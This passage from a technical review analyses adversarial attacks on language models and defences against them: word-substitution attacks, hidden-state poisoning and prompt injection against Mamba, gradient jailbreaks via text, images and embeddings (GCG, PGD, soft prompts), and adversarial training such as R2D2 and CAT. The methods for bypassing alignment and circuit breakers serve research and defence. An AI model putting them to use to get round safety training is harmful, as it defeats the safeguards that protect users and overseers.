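BERT's lead in the table cannot be attributed to attention, because the three models differed in many other ways. BERT had been pretrained as a whole network, while the CNN and LSTM started with pretrained word vectors and otherwise random weights. The CNN was also much smaller, with about 240,000 weights in its convolutions. The choice of word vectors can matter too, since La Malfa and colleagues found that CNNs and LSTMs were less robust with higher-dimensional embeddings.

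Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, tested the confound directly. They compared an LSTM, BERT, and a smaller BERT with three layers and no pretraining on classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative. They attacked 100 reviews that all the models had classified correctly, and each attack could replace only one word. The table gives attack success rates, so a lower rate means a more robust model.

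| Attack | LSTM | Small BERT, not pretrained | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | 1.1% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Synonym from a fixed list | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Replace the word with the highest attention score | 62% | 35% | 17% |
| Replace the word with the lowest attention score | 16% | 32% | 11% |
| Greedy search with a similarity constraint | 78% | 53% | 50% |

The greedy search first finds the most influential word by blanking out each word in turn. It then looks for a replacement that changes the label but moves the embedding of the whole sentence as little as possible. Under this attack, one of the two strongest, the small transformer did 25 points better than the LSTM, and BERT did only three points better than the small transformer. The small transformer was the least accurate of the three on the full test set (87.3%, compared with 90.7% for the LSTM), so better overall accuracy does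 not explain its advantage over the LSTM under attack.

Pretraining appears to matter more under the synonym attack, whose success rate fell by 12 points from the LSTM to the small transformer and by another nine from the small transformer to BERT. However, BERT also had four times as many layers as the small transformer, so the nine-point drop doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from that of depth. With 100 reviews, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

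Hsieh and colleagues concluded that transformers were consistently more robust, pretrained or not. But in their own table, replacing the word with the lowest attention score fooled the small transformer twice as often as the LSTM. The attention attacks are also hard to compare across models. The LSTM had a single attention layer just before its classifier, where a high score probably marks a decisive word. The attack on the transformers used scores from the first of several layers.

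A more serious problem is that many of the altered reviews may no longer have had their original meaning. One successful attack on BERT changed a review to call a pizzeria "ostensibly a nice treat", which is arguably no longer praise. When people labelled the reviews altered by the greedy search, they gave the original label 68.8% of the time for attacks on BERT and only 52.1% for attacks on the LSTM, where guessing would give 50%. Multiplying each attack success rate by the matching human figure gives about 34% for BERT and 41% for the LSTM, which shrinks the gap from 28 points to about six. This correction is crude, because people also mislabel unaltered reviews and sometimes guess right. Even so, much of the LSTM's apparent weakness could come from a similarity constraint that worked less well on the LSTM. The attacks on the small transformer have no human labels, so the most important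 comparison can't be corrected in this way.

On MultiNLI, another task about whether one sentence follows from another, the greedy search fooled the LSTM in 95% of cases and BERT in 75%. Hsieh and colleagues left out the small transformer because it could not learn the task well enough, so this comparison has the same confound as Jin and colleagues' table.

Translation models can be compared without BERT's kind of pretraining. Hsieh and colleagues changed up to three words per sentence to try to force a chosen word into the output, which worked for 27.5% of sentences with an LSTM and 10.5% with a transformer. With one typing error per sentence, BLEU, a score for translation quality, fell from 25.1 to 13.4 for the LSTM and from 34.9 to 26.0 for the transformer. But they trained the LSTM on 453,000 sentence pairs and downloaded an already trained transformer that was much better at translating,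 so training may explain part of this gap too.

### Why attention might limit the damage

Hsieh and colleagues explain the transformers' advantage by how a change to one word spreads. The attention score between positions i and j is

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼ

where W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices. If the attacker changes word j by Δ, then for every other position i only one score changes, by xᵢᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ Δ. Suppose that the word vectors are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions and that Δ has length at most δ. The expected size of the change is then at most

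Cδ / √d, with C = ‖W_Q‖ · ‖W_K‖

The bound is small when d is large because most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to any given direction. For d = 768, as in BERT, and C = δ = 1, the bound is about 0.04. In a recurrent network, by contrast, each state depends on the one before it, so a changed word alters every later state. In experiments by Hsieh and colleagues, one-word attacks moved the internal vectors by 0.83 times their length in the LSTM and 0.56 times in BERT.

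The measurement fits the explanation, but the theorem supports it only weakly. If C is 100, the bound rises to 3.6, and a score change of that size can multiply a word's unnormalised attention weight by about 37. Trained word vectors may also be unevenly spread. Lovisotto and colleagues found that queries and keys in vision transformers form separate clusters, which lets one changed patch attract attention from almost every position. The theorem covers only the attention scores in the first layer. It does not cover the change in the value vector or the later layers, where the disturbance gradually spreads to the whole sentence.

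The CNN results are harder to reconcile with this explanation. The CNN that Jin and colleagues attacked had filters three, four and five words wide, so a changed word could affect at most 12 filter positions. If limiting the spread of a change were enough, that CNN should have been very robust, yet it had the lowest accuracy after the attack on all five datasets. The reason may be that it was smaller than BERT and not pretrained, but those differences may then also explain much of BERT's advantage.

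*Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention* (2024) reports very high attack success rates against pretrained language models after altering about 1% of the attention scores. This shows that a model can depend on a small number of scores. It does not refute the explanation, because the attack changes scores inside the model, which someone who can only edit the text cannot do directly.

### Differences among transformers

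Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, attacked ten transformers fine-tuned to detect hate speech, political bias and gender bias. They fully fine-tuned two versions of BERT, two of RoBERTa and three of GPT-2. For GPT-2 XL, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. BERT and RoBERTa let every token attend to the whole text, while GPT-2, Phi-2 and Gemma use masked attention, as models that generate text do.

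The attack success rate, averaged over the three tasks and two word-substitution attacks, was about 48% for the two BERT models, 43% for the three fully fine-tuned GPT-2 models and 41% for the two RoBERTa models. RoBERTa has essentially the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained differently, and its rate was seven points lower. GPT-2, which uses masked attention, fell between them. The three LoRA models were the easiest to fool, at 50% for GPT-2 XL and Phi-2 and 56% for Gemma, but they were also the largest, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the fine-tuning method from that of size.

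More training data doesn't reliably make a model more robust. When Turbal and colleagues trained BERT on 12,000 examples of a related kind of bias before training it on 600 examples of gender bias, its accuracy rose from 76.8% to 77.8%, but the attack success rate also rose, from 43.6% to 55.8%. A comparison of architectures therefore can't control for differences in training just by noting which models were pretrained.

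### State-space models

State-space models are the main current alternative to transformers for language. Like recurrent networks, they carry a hidden state from one token to the next:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ and yₜ = C hₜ

Here xₜ is the current token's vector, hₜ is the hidden state and yₜ is the output. In S4, an early model of this type, the matrices are the same for every token. Mamba, a later model, computes them partly from the current token, so the token affects how much of the old state the model keeps.

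Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, tested S4, a CNN and an LSTM on IMDB. Without a defence, the CNN and LSTM kept at most 2.6% accuracy under three word-substitution attacks. They then trained all three architectures with a penalty on how strongly each input number can affect each output number. With this training, the CNN kept 76.3% accuracy under an attack using synonyms from the dictionary WordNet, the LSTM 76.8% and S4 only 49.4%.

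The penalty cut the total sensitivity it measures by 62% in the CNN but only 43% in S4, so S4 may be harder to protect, or this defence may suit it less well. The BERT results came from a separate experiment with different attack settings, so they can't be used to compare S4 with a transformer.

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, came closer to a matched comparison by pairing Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size, trained on the same text with the same maximum input length. Their attack inserts a short phrase that makes Mamba overwrite its hidden state. If each token of the phrase shrinks the old state to at most 0.3 times its size, six tokens leave at most 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%, of it. A transformer can still attend to the tokens before the phrase.

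Each prompt contained the abstract of a research paper, the inserted phrase, six unrelated abstracts and true-or-false questions about the first abstract. Mamba answered about 62% of the questions correctly without the phrase and about 55% with it, averaged over seven phrases. Five of the seven phrases caused a statistically significant drop. Pythia went from about 52% to 53%, but guessing gives 50%, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

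To rule out this floor effect, Le Mercier and colleagues added SmolLM3-3B, a transformer trained to follow instructions. It answered nearly every question correctly with or without the phrases, and they conclude that the difference is architectural. But Jamba, a much larger instruction-trained model in which seven eighths of the layers are Mamba layers, was just as unaffected. They suggest that its attention layers may have protected it, but its size or instruction training may also explain the result. The test is too easy to distinguish between these explanations, because both kinds of model score almost 100% on it.

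The second test used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model is supposed to process as data. When the attacker put several tricks before these instructions, including a fake answer to the original task, the attack's success score rose from 0.49 to 0.74 for Jamba and from 0.40 to 0.51 for the transformer Llama-3.1-8B, but fell from 0.27 to 0.17 for Llama-3.3-70B. The fake answer alone raised the score by a factor of about 1.46 for both Jamba and Llama-3.3-70B. The combination lowered the score for Llama-3.3-70B because it also included a command to ignore earlier instructions, which made that model harder to attack.

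Le Mercier and colleagues say they knew of no open, instruction-trained Mamba model comparable to SmolLM3, and they base their claim about architecture on the mechanism rather than the model comparison. The mechanism is plausible and concerns a weakness of Mamba that attention avoids, but it does not show that transformers are more robust to other attacks, such as word substitution or jailbreaks.

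There still appears to be no matched comparison of a transformer and a non-transformer language model that both perform the task well before the attack, which is the main gap in the evidence on architecture in language. Such a comparison would require training both models at the same size on the same text, fine-tuning them in the same way and giving the attacker the same budget. Singh and colleagues made a similar comparison for images by replacing attention with convolution in an otherwise similar network.

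## The same transformer attacked through images and through text

Architectures are hard to compare on text because the available models differ in many other ways. Comparing kinds of input is easier, because many language models now accept images as well as text, and an attacker can try to force the same forbidden output from the same model through either one. If the attack works through pixels but fails through tokens, the language model's architecture and training cannot explain the difference, because they are the same in both cases.

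In most of these multimodal models, a vision encoder (usually a ViT) turns the picture into a list of vectors. A small projection network then maps the vectors into the space of the language model's token embeddings. The language model processes the mapped vectors like token embeddings, although they need not match any row of its embedding table. An attacker who changes pixels can therefore give the language model inputs that no text can produce.

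### From a gradient to a token

Text is harder to attack than images because an attacker can't change a token in small steps, only keep it or replace it with a different one. The number of possible inputs doesn't explain the difference, since images have far more. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, the size that Llama 2 uses, can take 32,000²⁰ forms, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to try. With a budget of 4/255, each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 by 224 picture can take up to nine whole-number values, and the number of possible pictures has more than 143,000 digits. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works in this larger space because it can take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

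The gradient can still estimate what a replacement would do. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position, and let e_a and e_b be the embeddings of the current token a and a candidate b. To first order, the swap changes the loss by

L(b) − L(a) ≈ g · (e_b − e_a)

Ebrahimi and colleagues used this estimate in HotFlip, a 2017 attack on text classifiers. The estimate takes little compute, because one gradient computation gives g for every position, and dot products then score every token in the vocabulary. But it assumes the loss changes linearly between the two embeddings. The error grows roughly with the square of the distance between them, which can be large.

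Suppose that an embedding is a single number z, the loss is 2z − z², and the attacker wants to raise it. The current token is at z = 0, and the two candidate replacements are at 1 and 3. The slope of the loss at 0 is 2, so the gradient predicts gains of 2 and 6. The true gains are 1 and −3, so an attacker who picks the token with the largest predicted gain chooses the one at 3 and lowers the loss.

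If z were a pixel value, the attacker could move by 1/255 instead. The predicted gain would be about 0.0078, only 0.2% more than the true gain. The slope shrinks as z grows, so repeated steps would take the attacker to z = 1, where the loss peaks.

### Shortlists and relaxations

Against a chat model, the attacker usually fixes the opening words of a compliant reply, t₁ to tₘ, and searches for a prompt x that makes them likely. The loss is

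L(x) = −(1/m) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

and the attacker now tries to lower it. One family of methods uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist of replacements. It then runs the model on each candidate and keeps the best. In the example above, this would reveal the true gains of 1 and −3, at the cost of one extra run per candidate. The best-known method of this kind is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, point out that an exact gradient would make the shortlist unnecessary, because the top candidate would always be the right one. The long shortlists that GCG needs therefore reflect how poor the estimate is.

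Relaxed methods make small steps possible again by letting each position hold a weighted mixture of tokens during the search. Geisler and colleagues' version of PGD for text is one such method. The difficulty is that the attacker must then replace each mixture with a real token. Suppose the vocabulary in the example contained only the tokens at 0 and 3. A mixture of two thirds of the first and one third of the second lies at z = 1, where the loss reaches its maximum of 1. The real tokens give losses of only 0 and −3, so the attacker loses everything the search had gained.

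Other attacks use a second language model, rather than gradients, to write and revise the prompts. The resulting text is readable, but little in these methods comes from research on images.

### Text attacks and image attacks on aligned models

Carlini and colleagues (2023) used both images and text to attack aligned models, which developers train to be helpful and to avoid harmful output. They tried to make the model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens at the end of a harmless conversation. They counted an attack as successful if a simple search found the chosen words in the output.

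The attacker could write up to 30 tokens, either before or after the user's question. The chat software then added a marker to open the model's turn, and the attacker could not change this marker. Earlier work had let attackers control the tokens right up to the reply, which makes the attack much easier. The team used the two strongest text attacks then available: ARCA, which changes one token at a time, and GBDA, which optimises probabilities over tokens.

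| Model | ARCA, before the question | GBDA, before | ARCA, after the question | GBDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (no chat training or alignment) | 67% | 12% | 84% | 16% |
| LLaMA (trained to chat, not aligned) | 2% | 1% | 61% | 10% |
| Vicuna (aligned version of LLaMA) | 6% | 0% | 8% | 1% |

The attacks mostly failed on Vicuna, but alignment may not be the reason, because ARCA also failed on LLaMA, which had no alignment training, when its tokens came before the question. The word search may even have overstated the success rates. For example, Vicuna once produced the toxic phrase and then added that it was only joking.

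To tell a robust model from a weak attack, Carlini and colleagues built tests that they knew had a solution. They took phrases from Wikipedia, put large numbers of token sequences in front of each one, and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. After "Barack", for example, the next token is almost always "Obama", but after "The first name [Barack", GPT-2 may produce the rarer "]" instead. The attack then had to find any sequence that, when placed before the phrase, made GPT-2 produce the rare token.

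ARCA solved 11.1% of these tests and GBDA solved 3.1%. Giving the attacks ten times as many tokens raised the figures to 30.6% and 9.5%. The rare tokens had a frequency of about one in a million, so trying a million random sequences should find a solution more often than not. The attacks were therefore missing solutions that random guessing would find, so their failure on Vicuna was not evidence that Vicuna was robust.

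The tests do not prove that Vicuna had a weakness. They used only GPT-2, because the exhaustive search required too much computation for larger models. The rare tokens were also not harmful. The team argues that GPT-2 is the easier target, so an attack that fails on it is unlikely to succeed on an aligned model.

The image attacks were far more successful than the text attacks. PGD succeeded in 100% of cases on all four multimodal systems: LLaMA Adapter, LLaVA and two versions of Mini GPT-4. Mini GPT-4 offers the cleanest comparison with the text experiment, because its designers connected a vision encoder to Vicuna without changing Vicuna's weights. LLaVA also uses Vicuna, but its designers trained it further.

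The attack started from random pixels and could change them by effectively any amount, but small changes were enough. The average change had a Euclidean length of 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.5 and 3.9 for the other systems. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 2.5 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 picture alters each value by less than 2/255. The study calls LLaVA ten times as vulnerable as the other systems, but these lengths differ only by a factor of three to five.

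Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would also make aligned models produce harmful output. Their reasons were that image attacks had found embeddings that do this and that existing text attacks missed solutions known to exist. The first reason is weaker because an image can place a vector anywhere between the rows of the embedding table, and a harmful region between the rows may contain no token.

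### Changing the embeddings directly

An image attack passes through a vision encoder, which might itself be the weak point. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, removed it by attacking the embeddings directly. They appended a few freely chosen vectors to the embeddings of a harmful request and repeated the step

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − α · sgn( ∇L( F(x ‖ eₜ), y ) )

where eₜ stands for the added vectors after t steps, x for the embeddings of the request, ‖ for joining the two, F for the language model and y for the start of a compliant reply. This is the update rule of PGD with the sign reversed, because the attacker wants to lower the loss. It needs no projection, because Schwinn and colleagues set no limit on the size of the perturbation.

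The attack succeeded on 100% of the harmful requests for all five models in the main comparison. Two of them, versions of Mistral and Llama 3, had "circuit breakers", a defence that disrupts the internal representations behind harmful output. The attack needed ten times as many steps against these two models. The scoring favoured the attacker, since the team checked the output at twenty points during the search and counted a single harmful reply as a success.

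Language models are therefore vulnerable to continuous changes even without a vision encoder. Text attacks on the same models had much lower success rates in many cases, so the restriction to real tokens protects a model more than its weights do. An attacker who has the weights can bypass this restriction by feeding the model any vectors, whereas a customer of a closed model can usually send only text and pictures.

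This kind of attack can also recover knowledge that a model is supposed to have lost. Schwinn and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 2 whose developers had tried to make it forget the Harry Potter books, and the attack extracted more information than direct questions did. They also used models under attack to write jailbreaks in ordinary text, so a continuous attack can help an attacker who later has to use real tokens. Defenders use the same perturbations in training.

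### A model that turns images into tokens

Chameleon, a family of models from Meta, instead converts pictures into discrete tokens. Its image tokeniser encodes a picture as 1,024 vectors and replaces each one with an entry from a fixed list. The language model receives these tokens in the same way as text tokens. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves every token the same, so the true gradient with respect to the pixels is zero almost everywhere. Chameleon can therefore help show whether images are easier to attack because they are images or because they are continuous.

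In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) got around the missing gradient with a "tokeniser shortcut", a small network that imitates the tokeniser but has usable gradients. The idea comes from research on image classifiers, where attackers had used smooth approximations to defeat defences that round pixel values. One version of the shortcut outputs embeddings directly, while the other outputs probabilities over the vocabulary and so stays closer to real tokens.

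The probability version worked poorly at first because its softmax was saturated, the same problem Jain and Dutta had studied in the attention layers of image classifiers. A remedy similar to theirs, making the softmax less confident, raised the success rate from 12.9% to 71.3%. This form of gradient masking therefore also occurs in a multimodal language model.

The table shows attack success rates on 80 harmful requests for the smaller model, Chameleon-7B. In the first two columns, the attacker optimises a separate image or text for each request. In the last column, a single image or text optimised on ten other requests is tested on all 80. Without an attack, the model gave an unsafe answer to 2.5% of the requests.

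| Attack | One per request | One per request, real tokeniser | One for all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, embedding shortcut | 70.0% | 0.0% | 72.5% |
| Image, probability shortcut | 71.3% | 47.5% | 53.8% |
| Text (GCG) | 63.8% | – | 50.0% |

The headline figure of 72.5% comes from a model that still contains the shortcut. This modified model accepts continuous vectors, so the experiment resembles the embedding-space attack more than an attack on the version of Chameleon that people use. When the team sent the separately optimised images through the real tokeniser, the embedding version failed completely and the probability version succeeded for 47.5% of the requests. Text attacks, which don't pass through an image tokeniser, succeeded for 63.8%. Images lost their advantage once the attacker had to use real image tokens, which suggests that the advantage came from the continuous input.

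Even with the shortcut in place, 71.3% against 63.8% is a difference of only six requests, but the difference in computation is clearer. The image attack optimised 1,024 tokens and the text attack only 20, yet Rando and colleagues estimate that the image attack needed about 400,000 units of computation per success and the text attack 1,060,000. Most of the text attack's computation goes into running the model on shortlisted candidates, which the image attack does not need. The estimate leaves out the computation used to train the shortcut.

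Rando and colleagues also attacked a version of Chameleon with circuit breakers trained only on text. The success rate of the separately optimised attacks fell to between 0% and 3.8% for images and to 10.0% for text. The defence therefore helped against a kind of input it was not trained on, probably because it acts on representations inside the language model that both kinds of input have to pass through. But circuit breakers often made Chameleon produce gibberish, so part of the protection came from damage to the model. The image attack may also have been too weak, since Schwinn and colleagues broke two other models with the same type of defence in every case.

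A second defence worked only on text. It rejects prompts with high perplexity, which means the model assigns their tokens low probability. The optimised text looks like nonsense and raised average perplexity, but the optimised images lowered it slightly compared with ordinary pictures.

### Transferability and the vision encoder

Jailbreak images seem to transfer between models much less well than adversarial images often transfer between classifiers. Those made on Chameleon-7B never succeeded on the larger Chameleon-30B. On LLaVA-1.6, they raised the share of unsafe answers only from 8.8% to 10.0%, whereas the best GCG text attack raised it to 41.3%. Text attacks also transferred poorly to Chameleon-30B, succeeding at most 6.3% of the time.

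Jailbreak images also transfer poorly between models without Chameleon's unusual design. Rando and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Schaeffer and colleagues of models with separate vision encoders, in which the images worked on the models used to make them but not on others. Optimising an image against several models at once did not solve the problem. Which input is easier to attack therefore depends on what the attacker knows. Images are easier with access to the weights, but text may be a better choice against an unknown model.

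Malik, Naseer and Khan offered a possible explanation in June 2026, though for attacks that degrade a model's answers rather than jailbreak it. They paired each of four vision encoders with the same language model in the LLaVA framework. CLIP is the standard encoder, and FARE is a version of CLIP with additional adversarial training. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G come from much larger adversarial training runs. The table shows the quality of image captions under attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Quality is measured by CIDEr, which compares a caption with captions written by people, so a lower score means a more successful attack.

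| Images made on | Tested on CLIP | Tested on FARE | Tested on AdvXL-H | Tested on AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 126.5 | 117.9 | 108.4 | 110.4 |
| CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 | 108.4 | 109.8 |
| FARE | 44.9 | 19.1 | 105.3 | 104.6 |
| AdvXL-H | 111.8 | 96.6 | 44.1 | 95.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 113.8 | 100.2 | 93.1 | 46.6 |

Adversarial images made on CLIP ruined the captions of the CLIP model but had almost no effect on the other three. If the attack had mainly exploited the shared language model, it should have worked on all four. Malik and colleagues conclude that whether an attack transfers depends largely on the vision encoder, and that sharing a language model helps the attacker little.

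The study's results support its claim that adversarial images transfer weakly between different encoders better than its claim that they transfer strongly within a family. Images made on AdvXL-H lowered AdvXL-G's score by 14%, but they lowered the score of FARE, from the other family, by 18%. Within the CLIP family, images made on FARE cut CLIP's score by 65%, while images made on CLIP cut FARE's by only 3%. A likely reason for this asymmetry is that an attack strong enough to fool an adversarially trained encoder also fools an ordinary one.

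Combining encoders gave similar evidence. Under attack at 8/255, a model with AdvXL-G alone had a caption score of 75.6, one with CLIP alone had 8.4, and one with both had only 10.9, because the attacker needed only to corrupt the features from CLIP.

A more robust image encoder can also protect the language model behind it. Under a stronger attack at the same budget, the average caption score was 1.1 with standard CLIP and 41.6 with an encoder of the same architecture adversarially trained at large scale on pictures and their captions. On unaltered pictures, the scores were close (100.3 and 96.1). Malik and colleagues also report that robust encoders led to much less toxic output under image jailbreaks, although the encoders had not been trained on jailbreaks. Adversarial training from vision therefore carries over to language models that take images as input, as long as the attack comes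 through the image.

Given these findings, the vision encoders may partly explain the 100% success rate from 2023, since they were ordinary image models without adversarial training. They cannot be the whole explanation, because the embedding-space attack used no encoder and also succeeded every time.

### Techniques from image classifiers in a text attack

Li and colleagues used methods from image research to improve the gradient for tokens. In a transfer attack on an image classifier, the gradient comes from a substitute model and only roughly matches the target's. A gradient with respect to a token is also a rough guide, because it describes small changes that the attacker cannot make. The researchers therefore reasoned that methods for correcting the first mismatch might also correct the second.

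They chose two methods that had been effective on vision transformers in a benchmark. Some other candidates were unsuitable. For example, Naseer and colleagues' method requires the intermediate layers to predict the output well on their own.

The Skip Gradient Method uses a feature that most modern CNNs and transformers share. Each block adds its result to its input instead of replacing it:

zₘ₊₁ = zₘ + Rₘ(zₘ)

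Here zₘ is the input to block m, and Rₘ is an attention layer or a small feedforward network. The derivative of the block is 1 + ∇Rₘ, where the 1 comes from the skip connection that carries zₘ forward unchanged. The method leaves the model unchanged but replaces this derivative with 1 + γ∇Rₘ, with γ between 0 and 1, so a larger share of the gradient flows through the skip connections.

This method carried over without changes. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it raised GCG's success rate from 38% to 62%. When the team weakened the gradient through the skip connections instead, the rate fell to 0%. In most blocks, the two parts of the gradient pointed in partly opposite directions and so partly cancelled. To see which part was the better guide, the team changed one token, recorded its effect on each branch, and inserted one branch's altered values into an otherwise unaltered run. The values from the skip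 connections affected the loss much more than those from the other branch.

The Intermediate Level Attack did not carry over directly from image classifiers to Llama 2. It starts from a preliminary attack, records the direction in which a middle layer's activations moved, and then pushes further in that direction instead of following the gradient. This works better than following the gradient on image classifiers, but on Llama 2 it lowered the share of attacks that produced the exact target phrase from 54% to 44%.

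A language model holds a separate vector for each token, and Li and colleagues traced the failure to the different roles these vectors play. The gradient predicted changes in the loss better than the recorded direction did for the last token of the prompt, which determines the first word of the reply, but worse for the tokens of the target phrase. Applying the method to a single token's vector instead of the whole layer raised the exact-match rate to 70%.

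The table gives attack success rates on 100 harmful requests. The first results column uses GCG as its designers recommend. The others use a much shorter list of candidates, which on the Llama and Mistral models cuts the running time to about 4% of the original.

| Model | GCG, full search | GCG, short search | + skip gradient | + adapted intermediate level | + both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 44% | 38% | 62% | 59% | 68% |
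| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 40% | 33% | 43% | 48% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 92% | 74% | 88% | 80% | 93% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 61% | 59% | 64% | 61% | 68% |

The rise from 38% to 68% thus compares attacks that use the same amount of computation. The gain over the full search is 24 percentage points. On Mistral, the two methods together only matched the full search, so they reduced computation without making the attack stronger. That still matters to an attacker, who can make a suffix in 3 minutes instead of 85.

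Even with a better search, an attack can reach the substitute goal, the target phrase, without producing harmful output. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, 87% of the combined attacks produced the exact target phrase, but only 68% led to harmful output. So in at least 19% of the attacks, the model began by agreeing but then wrote something that the judge did not count as harmful.

For a single suffix meant to work on many requests, the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 60.3%. The ten runs behind the 26.7% average ranged from 0.4% to 55.8%, so comparing one run of each attack could have given almost any result. Suffixes made on Llama 2 also worked somewhat better on the closed model GPT-3.5-Turbo, where the average rose from 38.3% to 45.2%. *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) also found that the skip-gradient technique improved the transfer of adversarial text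 from Vicuna to four other language models, though it used only two runs per setting.

### What has changed since 2023

The conjecture that better text attacks would break aligned models has proved correct. Against Vicuna, the better of the two text attacks that Carlini and colleagues tried succeeded in 8% of cases, while the four that Schwinn and colleagues compared in 2024 succeeded in between 65.5% and 100%. Even GCG, which had the lowest rate of the four, was much stronger than the earlier attacks, and it appeared later in 2023. The two experiments had different goals and judges, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but scoring differences are unlikely to explain all of it. On Llama 2, three of the four attacks succeeded in between 0.5% and 34.5% of cases and the fourth in 100%, so a test with only the weakest would have made the model look almost perfectly robust.

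Continuous attacks have kept their speed advantage. Schwinn and colleagues describe theirs as orders of magnitude faster than earlier attacks on text. This also helps defenders, who can test a model far more often when the attack is fast.

Multimodal models have also become more varied, and the success of an image attack now depends on whether the model tokenises images and how its developers trained the vision encoder. But most of the evidence comes from open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, and even the 2026 experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna language model. The reported success rates are therefore a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed against today's largest systems.

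Three text attacks had a 0% success rate against Llama 3 with circuit breakers, the most heavily defended model in the 2024 comparison, while the embedding-space attack had a 100% success rate. This matches the pattern from 2023. As with Vicuna, harmful inputs exist in the continuous space, but it is unclear whether any real text has the same effect. Testing the text attacks on that model in cases where a text solution is guaranteed to exist would at least show whether they are strong enough for their failure to be evidence that no such text exists.

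## Adversarial training of language models

Adversarial training, the main defence from image research, works about equally well for convolutional networks and transformers. A robust image encoder also protects the language model that uses its output against attacks through images. Training a language model to withstand attacks through text is harder because each training step requires a new attack on the model, and text attacks need far more computation than image attacks.

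### The cost of attacking text during training

Ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) on an image take ten gradient computations. Geisler and colleagues estimate that a typical discrete attack on text takes more than 100,000 model calls, most of them to test candidate prompts. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) count 513 forward passes (runs of the model) and one backward pass (a gradient computation) for each step of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), so 500 steps take 257,000 passes.

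In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) needed about 20 minutes on an A100 GPU to make one GCG prompt for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, generating eight new prompts for each of 500 training updates would take about 56 days on one A100.

In an early attempt in 2023, Jain and colleagues saved compute by training on a fixed collection of harmful prompts, but this did not make the model robust. A fixed prompt can stop working after a few updates, after which the model learns little from it.

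### Training on discrete attacks

Mazeika and colleagues reduced the computation needed for adversarial training by continuing old attacks where possible instead of starting new ones. Their method, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts, each paired with the opening of a compliant reply. At every training step it draws eight prompts, improves each with five GCG steps against the current model, and then updates the model's weights. Over 500 training steps, each place in the pool is drawn about 22 times and receives about 110 GCG steps. Every 50 updates, the method resets 20% of the pool to keep the prompts varied. The idea of reusing attacks comes from research on fast adversarial training for images.

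The loss for an attack prompt x has two parts:

−log p(refusal | x) − log(1 − p(target | x))

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to a reply. The first part makes a fixed refusal more likely, and the second makes the compliant opening less likely. A third part, the usual training loss on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful.

The team trained R2D2 from the base version of Mistral 7B in 16 hours on eight A100s. GCG succeeded against R2D2 in 5.9% of cases, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat. Zephyr 7B is the natural comparison because it is a chat model built from the same base with the same code. R2D2 was more robust than Zephyr against every attack in the study.

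The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, in which a second language model rewrites the request in readable prose. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may need to include several different attacks. Image models can have the same weakness. Singh and colleagues found it in a ResNet-50 when they tested the model on perturbations unseen in training.

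### Perturbing embeddings instead of tokens

Researchers working on text classifiers already had a method that needed less computation. In 2017, Miyato and colleagues trained recurrent classifiers on small adversarial changes to the word embeddings instead of the words. FreeLB, by Zhu and colleagues, did the same for BERT. Attacking embeddings takes much less computation because there are no candidates to test. However, much of this work was meant to improve accuracy on ordinary text, and the models only had to choose among a few labels.

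Xhonneux and colleagues adapted the idea to chat models and asked whether it would protect them against attacks made of real tokens. Their first method is continuous adversarial training (CAT). Let x be the embeddings of a harmful prompt, s a safe reply and h a harmful one. Let u be an ordinary prompt and r a good reply to it. Leaving out the weights on the terms, the objective is

min over θ of E[ −log p(s | x + δ*) + log p(h | x + δ*) ] + E[ −log p(r | u) ]

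where δ* is the perturbation that makes the harmful reply most likely:

δ* = the δ that maximises log p(h | x + δ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every token i

The first average is over harmful prompts. Its two terms raise the probability of the safe reply and lower that of the harmful one, with both probabilities computed under attack. The second average is over ordinary prompts, which the attack does not change.

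One training iteration goes as follows:

1. The trainer draws a batch of 64 examples, with about seven ordinary conversations for every harmful prompt. The safe reply to a harmful prompt is always "Sorry, I can't do that."
2. For each harmful prompt, the attack computes the gradient of log p(h | x + δ) with respect to δ and moves δ a small step in the direction of the gradient's sign. It keeps the perturbation of each token within Euclidean length ε, and repeats this ten times.
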